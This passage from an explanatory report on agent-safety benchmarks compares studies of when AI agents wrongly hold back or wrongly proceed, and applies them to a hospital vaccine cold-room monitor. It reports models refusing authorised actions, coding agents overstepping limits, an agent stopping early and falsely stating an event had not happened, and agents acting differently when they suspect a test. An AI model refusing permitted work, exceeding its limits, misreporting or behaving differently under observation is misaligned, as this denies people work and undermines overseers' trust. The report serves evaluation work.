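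Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting. They ran every scenario five times and scored the majority answer. The models wrongly held back on 471 of 1,677 opportunities (28.1%) and wrongly approved 15 of 1,500 unsafe actions (1.0%).

Many of the unsafe scenarios come from public incidents, and 13 "mirror" scenarios resemble well-known incidents but reverse the evidence. One pair is based on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully used averaged incomes to claim welfare debts. In the incident version, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices although a legal review has found the method unlawful. The agent held back in all 30 conditions. In the mirror, the agent is about to send a single notice, and signed checks have confirmed the legal basis, the recipient's records and the procedure. The agent proceeded in only six conditions.

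Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the incidents and 63.8% of the mirrors. This looks like the reverse of masking, with a familiar danger distracting the models from evidence that this case is safe. But the difference may partly reflect how Serdar and Mertayak wrote the answer key.

### Checking the answer key

Three people also judged the scenarios, and their majority view matched the key in 87.7% of them. When the models are scored against that majority view instead of the key, wrongful holds rise to 41.1% and wrongful approvals fall to 0.36%, so the models still err towards caution. But the gap between incidents and mirrors shrinks from about 35 points to about 4. The evidence that the models generally hold back too much is much stronger than the evidence that mirrors are especially difficult for them.

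Serdar and Mertayak also had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label the scenarios without seeing the key. The models' majority label matched the key in 97.2% of cases. Yet when the same models took the test, they wrongly withheld 20% to 41% of authorised actions. One possible reason is that models judge evidence better when asked to label it than when asked to permit an action.

The test software wrongly added a risk warning to 17 scenarios because their text contained certain words. In two mirrors, the trigger words were "eval" and "score", which appeared in references to signed audit tools. Without those 17 scenarios, wrongful holds fall to 19.4%.

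All 30 conditions blocked one of these mirrors, a credit-limit increase with completed and signed fairness checks. When every model fails in the same way, the scenario may be wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which three agents correctly located a fault on a power network, but an error in the grader's code marked them all wrong. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that the credit scenario and a similar one about hiring may leave out ordinary business conditions. Dropping both scenarios reduces wrongful holds to 25.5%.

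Nobody rated the difficulty of the scenarios, so the ones where the model should proceed may simply be harder. Serdar and Mertayak's company, AgentDock, also plans to train models on this kind of material, so it has an interest in showing that current models are too cautious. It has published the scenarios and every model's answers, so others can check them.

### Why benchmarks point in opposite directions

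SteerBench-Work suggests that models are too cautious, while the models in AgentAbstain were better at acting than at holding back. The coding agents in ImpasseBench continued too long, and the security agents in OpenSec shut things down too soon.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, found both errors when they tested seven models on 144 scenarios in staff administration and server management. In 120 of these, the agent lacked something it needed, such as a required detail, confirmation that an earlier step had worked, or permission. The other 24 were safe versions in which the user had supplied what was missing. Without added safeguards, Llama 3.1 8B blocked 50.8% of the hazardous actions and completed 91.7% of the safe tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 61.7% and completed 29.2%.

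Two models took both this test and SteerBench-Work, with very different results:

| Model | Test | Unsafe actions not blocked | Authorised actions not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Serdar and Mertayak | 0% | 31–36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | 31% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Serdar and Mertayak | 2–6% | 13–14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | 32% | 29% |

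Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the benchmarks disagree. The explanations below are inferences, because none of these studies changed one feature of a test while keeping the rest the same.

SteerBench-Work presents a single decision in isolation, with all the evidence in one short description and a direct question about whether the action may proceed. During a long task, the agent has to notice for itself that it has reached such a decision, perhaps 40 steps after reading the relevant warning.

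The tests also differ in how clear the agent's authority is. SteerBench-Work often supplies signed approvals, so a cautious model has many chances to be wrong. A bold model has more chances to be wrong in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, which mostly remove something the agent needs. In UnderSpecBench, another benchmark, cited by Serdar and Mertayak, coding agents given incomplete instructions overstepped at least one limit in 56% to 68% of runs.

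Finally, stopping leaves a task unfinished in some tests but not in others. In SteerBench-Work, a model that holds back just gives a different answer. A coding agent that stops abandons the repair it was asked to make, and if developers trained it to finish tasks, it may treat that as a failure. The same model could therefore seem too cautious in a questionnaire but reckless on a coding task.

A builder should choose a test that resembles the agent's real job and run it with the agent's real harness, because the harness can greatly affect the results. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian told GPT-4o in its prompt to pause before risky steps, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 79.2% to 4.2%. When the harness checked for missing details and permission before each action, GPT-4o completed 91.7% of the safe tasks, and the share of hazardous actions blocked rose from 53.3% to 90.0%.

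### What to report

A single score can't show whether tolerance is calibrated. For the cold room, a useful report would include six measures:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Share of warmings without a call in time, with and without T3's fault |
| False alarms | Needless calls per false reading and per year |
| Delay | Time from the start of warming to the call, including the slowest cases |
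| Cost-weighted loss | Expected yearly cost of calls and spoiled vaccine |
| Consistency | Share of episodes that the agent handles correctly in every repeat |
| Quality of explanation | Share of calls that give the true cause and the evidence for it |

Some benchmarks combine missed hazards and false alarms in one figure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests programs that check agents' work on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs. It subtracts the false-alarm rate on the clean runs from the detection rate on the faulty ones, so a checker that flags everything scores zero. This is a fair way to compare checkers, but it treats the two errors as equally bad. Serdar and Mertayak also report a score in which the hardest actions to undo count four times as much as the easiest. In the cold room, spoiled stock costs about 670 times as much as a call, so the hospital should weight the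 two errors by its own costs.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how long agents took to report a particular event on a simulated website, such as a share reaching a certain price. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happened, so any report of it was a false alarm. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of those 20 tasks when it could only pause for a set time between checks, and 95% with a tool that monitored the page and returned when the event seemed to have occurred. With only the pause, it sometimes stopped watching early and stated that the event had not happened. The monitoring tool also cut the median cost of a task from $1.17 to $0.23, although GPT-5.4 took about nine seconds longer to respond.

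SentinelBench calculates reaction times only from successful tasks, so an agent that misses every difficult event can look fast. For the cold room, a call made more than 75 minutes after warming starts should count as a missed hazard.

Repeated runs can reveal instability that an average doesn't show. In SteerBench-Work, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched off had the highest majority-answer accuracy, at 93.4%, but it was right all five times in only 79.2% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on its lowest reasoning setting had a majority-answer accuracy of 92.5% and was right all five times in 91.5% of scenarios, so it would be the better choice for a job in which each decision is made only once.

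Repeated runs also show whether failures are random. In BACKDROP, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt. With all the problems present, it solved only 44% even when Lia and Dipta counted the best of four attempts, so retrying would not have fixed most of the failures.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measure the quality of explanations by the share of stops in which the agent names what is missing. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 49.2% of its stops. When the checks were in the harness, the share was 100%, because the harness wrote the reason itself. But a stated reason can be wrong. If the agent calls to report a broken sensor while the vaccines are warming, the pharmacist may leave it until morning. The developer should therefore compare the stated cause with the actual cause in the simulator.

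### How many trials are enough

The calculation for a run of successful shuttle flights also applies to tests of an agent. If an agent catches all 300 simulated hazards, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. One miss in 300 raises that upper limit to about 1.6%.

A miss rate of 1% would cost the hospital up to about $1,500 in vaccine a year, which it could probably accept. A chemical plant might need to show that its agent misses fewer than one hazard in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. For hazards that serious, testing can't replace fixed limits in the harness.

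The trials also have to be independent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's 144 scenarios are variations on 24 originals. If a developer tested 300 variations on 24 warmings, and the agent either caught every variation of a given warming or missed them all, the test would count as only 24 trials. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

Small samples also make false-alarm rates uncertain. GPT-4o's 79.2% on safe tasks is 19 out of 24, which is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 91%. Comparing two conditions takes even more trials. The developer needs about 590 episodes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed hazards from 2% to 5%.

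After a developer changes their agent to fix a failure, the tool *AgentCheck* (2026) can replay the same injected fault to show whether the agent now handles it. But an agent adjusted until it passes the same 300 episodes may have learned to handle only those, so the 1% limit applies only to new episodes.

### Slow faults, new faults and recognised tests

Short episodes can't show whether an agent gets used to a fault. A developer could simulate ten weeks in which T3's false readings rise from two a day to eight, with the room warming early in some runs and late in others. The readings just before the warming should be the same in both. If the agent misses late warmings more often than early ones, the cause is probably its notes or its long history of false readings.

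Agents can perform worse just because a task takes longer, even when nothing in it is broken. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched their tasks from 10 to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 68% to 56% with the simpler waiting tool and from 75% to 69% with the better one. According to Microsoft's shorter account, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, the events in these tasks stay visible once they occur. A warning sign that soon disappears would be harder to catch. Liu and colleagues say AgentAbstain doesn't test slowly accumulating risk or changes that other people make during a task.

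Developers should also test an agent on kinds of fault that weren't in its training. If it was trained on false high readings, they could test it on a sensor stuck at 5 °C or one that reports Fahrenheit. Changing only the size or timing of the false readings would test memory more than judgement. An outside benchmark can't easily do this, because its designers rarely know which faults a model was trained on.

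An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. SentinelBench's 20 tasks without an event partly guard against this, since an agent that knew each task lasted ten minutes could otherwise always report the event just before the end. A developer can also run the same episodes with and without signs of a simulation, such as file names containing "test" or suspiciously round temperatures. If the agent misses more warmings in one version, neither result reliably predicts how it will behave in use.

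SteerBench-Work, AgentAbstain, *Designing for Doubt*, BACKDROP and SentinelBench don't measure how a tolerated fault masks a hazard, follow a known fault as it worsens, compare familiar kinds of fault with new ones, or check whether agents act differently when they suspect a test. They also don't follow agents after release. Other benchmarks may cover some of these gaps.

### Testing after release

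Live records quickly show how often an agent raises false alarms, because T3 gives about 60 false readings a month. They provide very little evidence about missed hazards. At 3.65 real warmings a year, the hospital would need 82 years to collect 300, and it would learn of some misses only from the recorders packed with the vaccines.

Drills can fill part of this gap. An engineer could warm both sensors by hand at an unannounced time, leaving the vaccines cold, and see whether the agent calls. If the agent had the 16% miss rate from the invented test, a weekly drill would have about an 88% chance of exposing at least one miss within 12 weeks. The 52 extra calls a year could tire the pharmacist, so the harness can redirect most of them to the engineer without telling the agent. A few should still reach the pharmacist to check that the phone works and that somebody answers.

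The hospital should repeat the four-condition test whenever the model, the harness or the list of tolerated faults changes. Serdar and Mertayak warn that their scores don't carry over when a provider updates a model. A provider may do that without any action by the hospital, so the harness can record which version answers each request and alert the owner when it changes. Until the new version passes the test, the harness can suspend T3's entry and call the pharmacist about every high reading, which costs about $120 a day.
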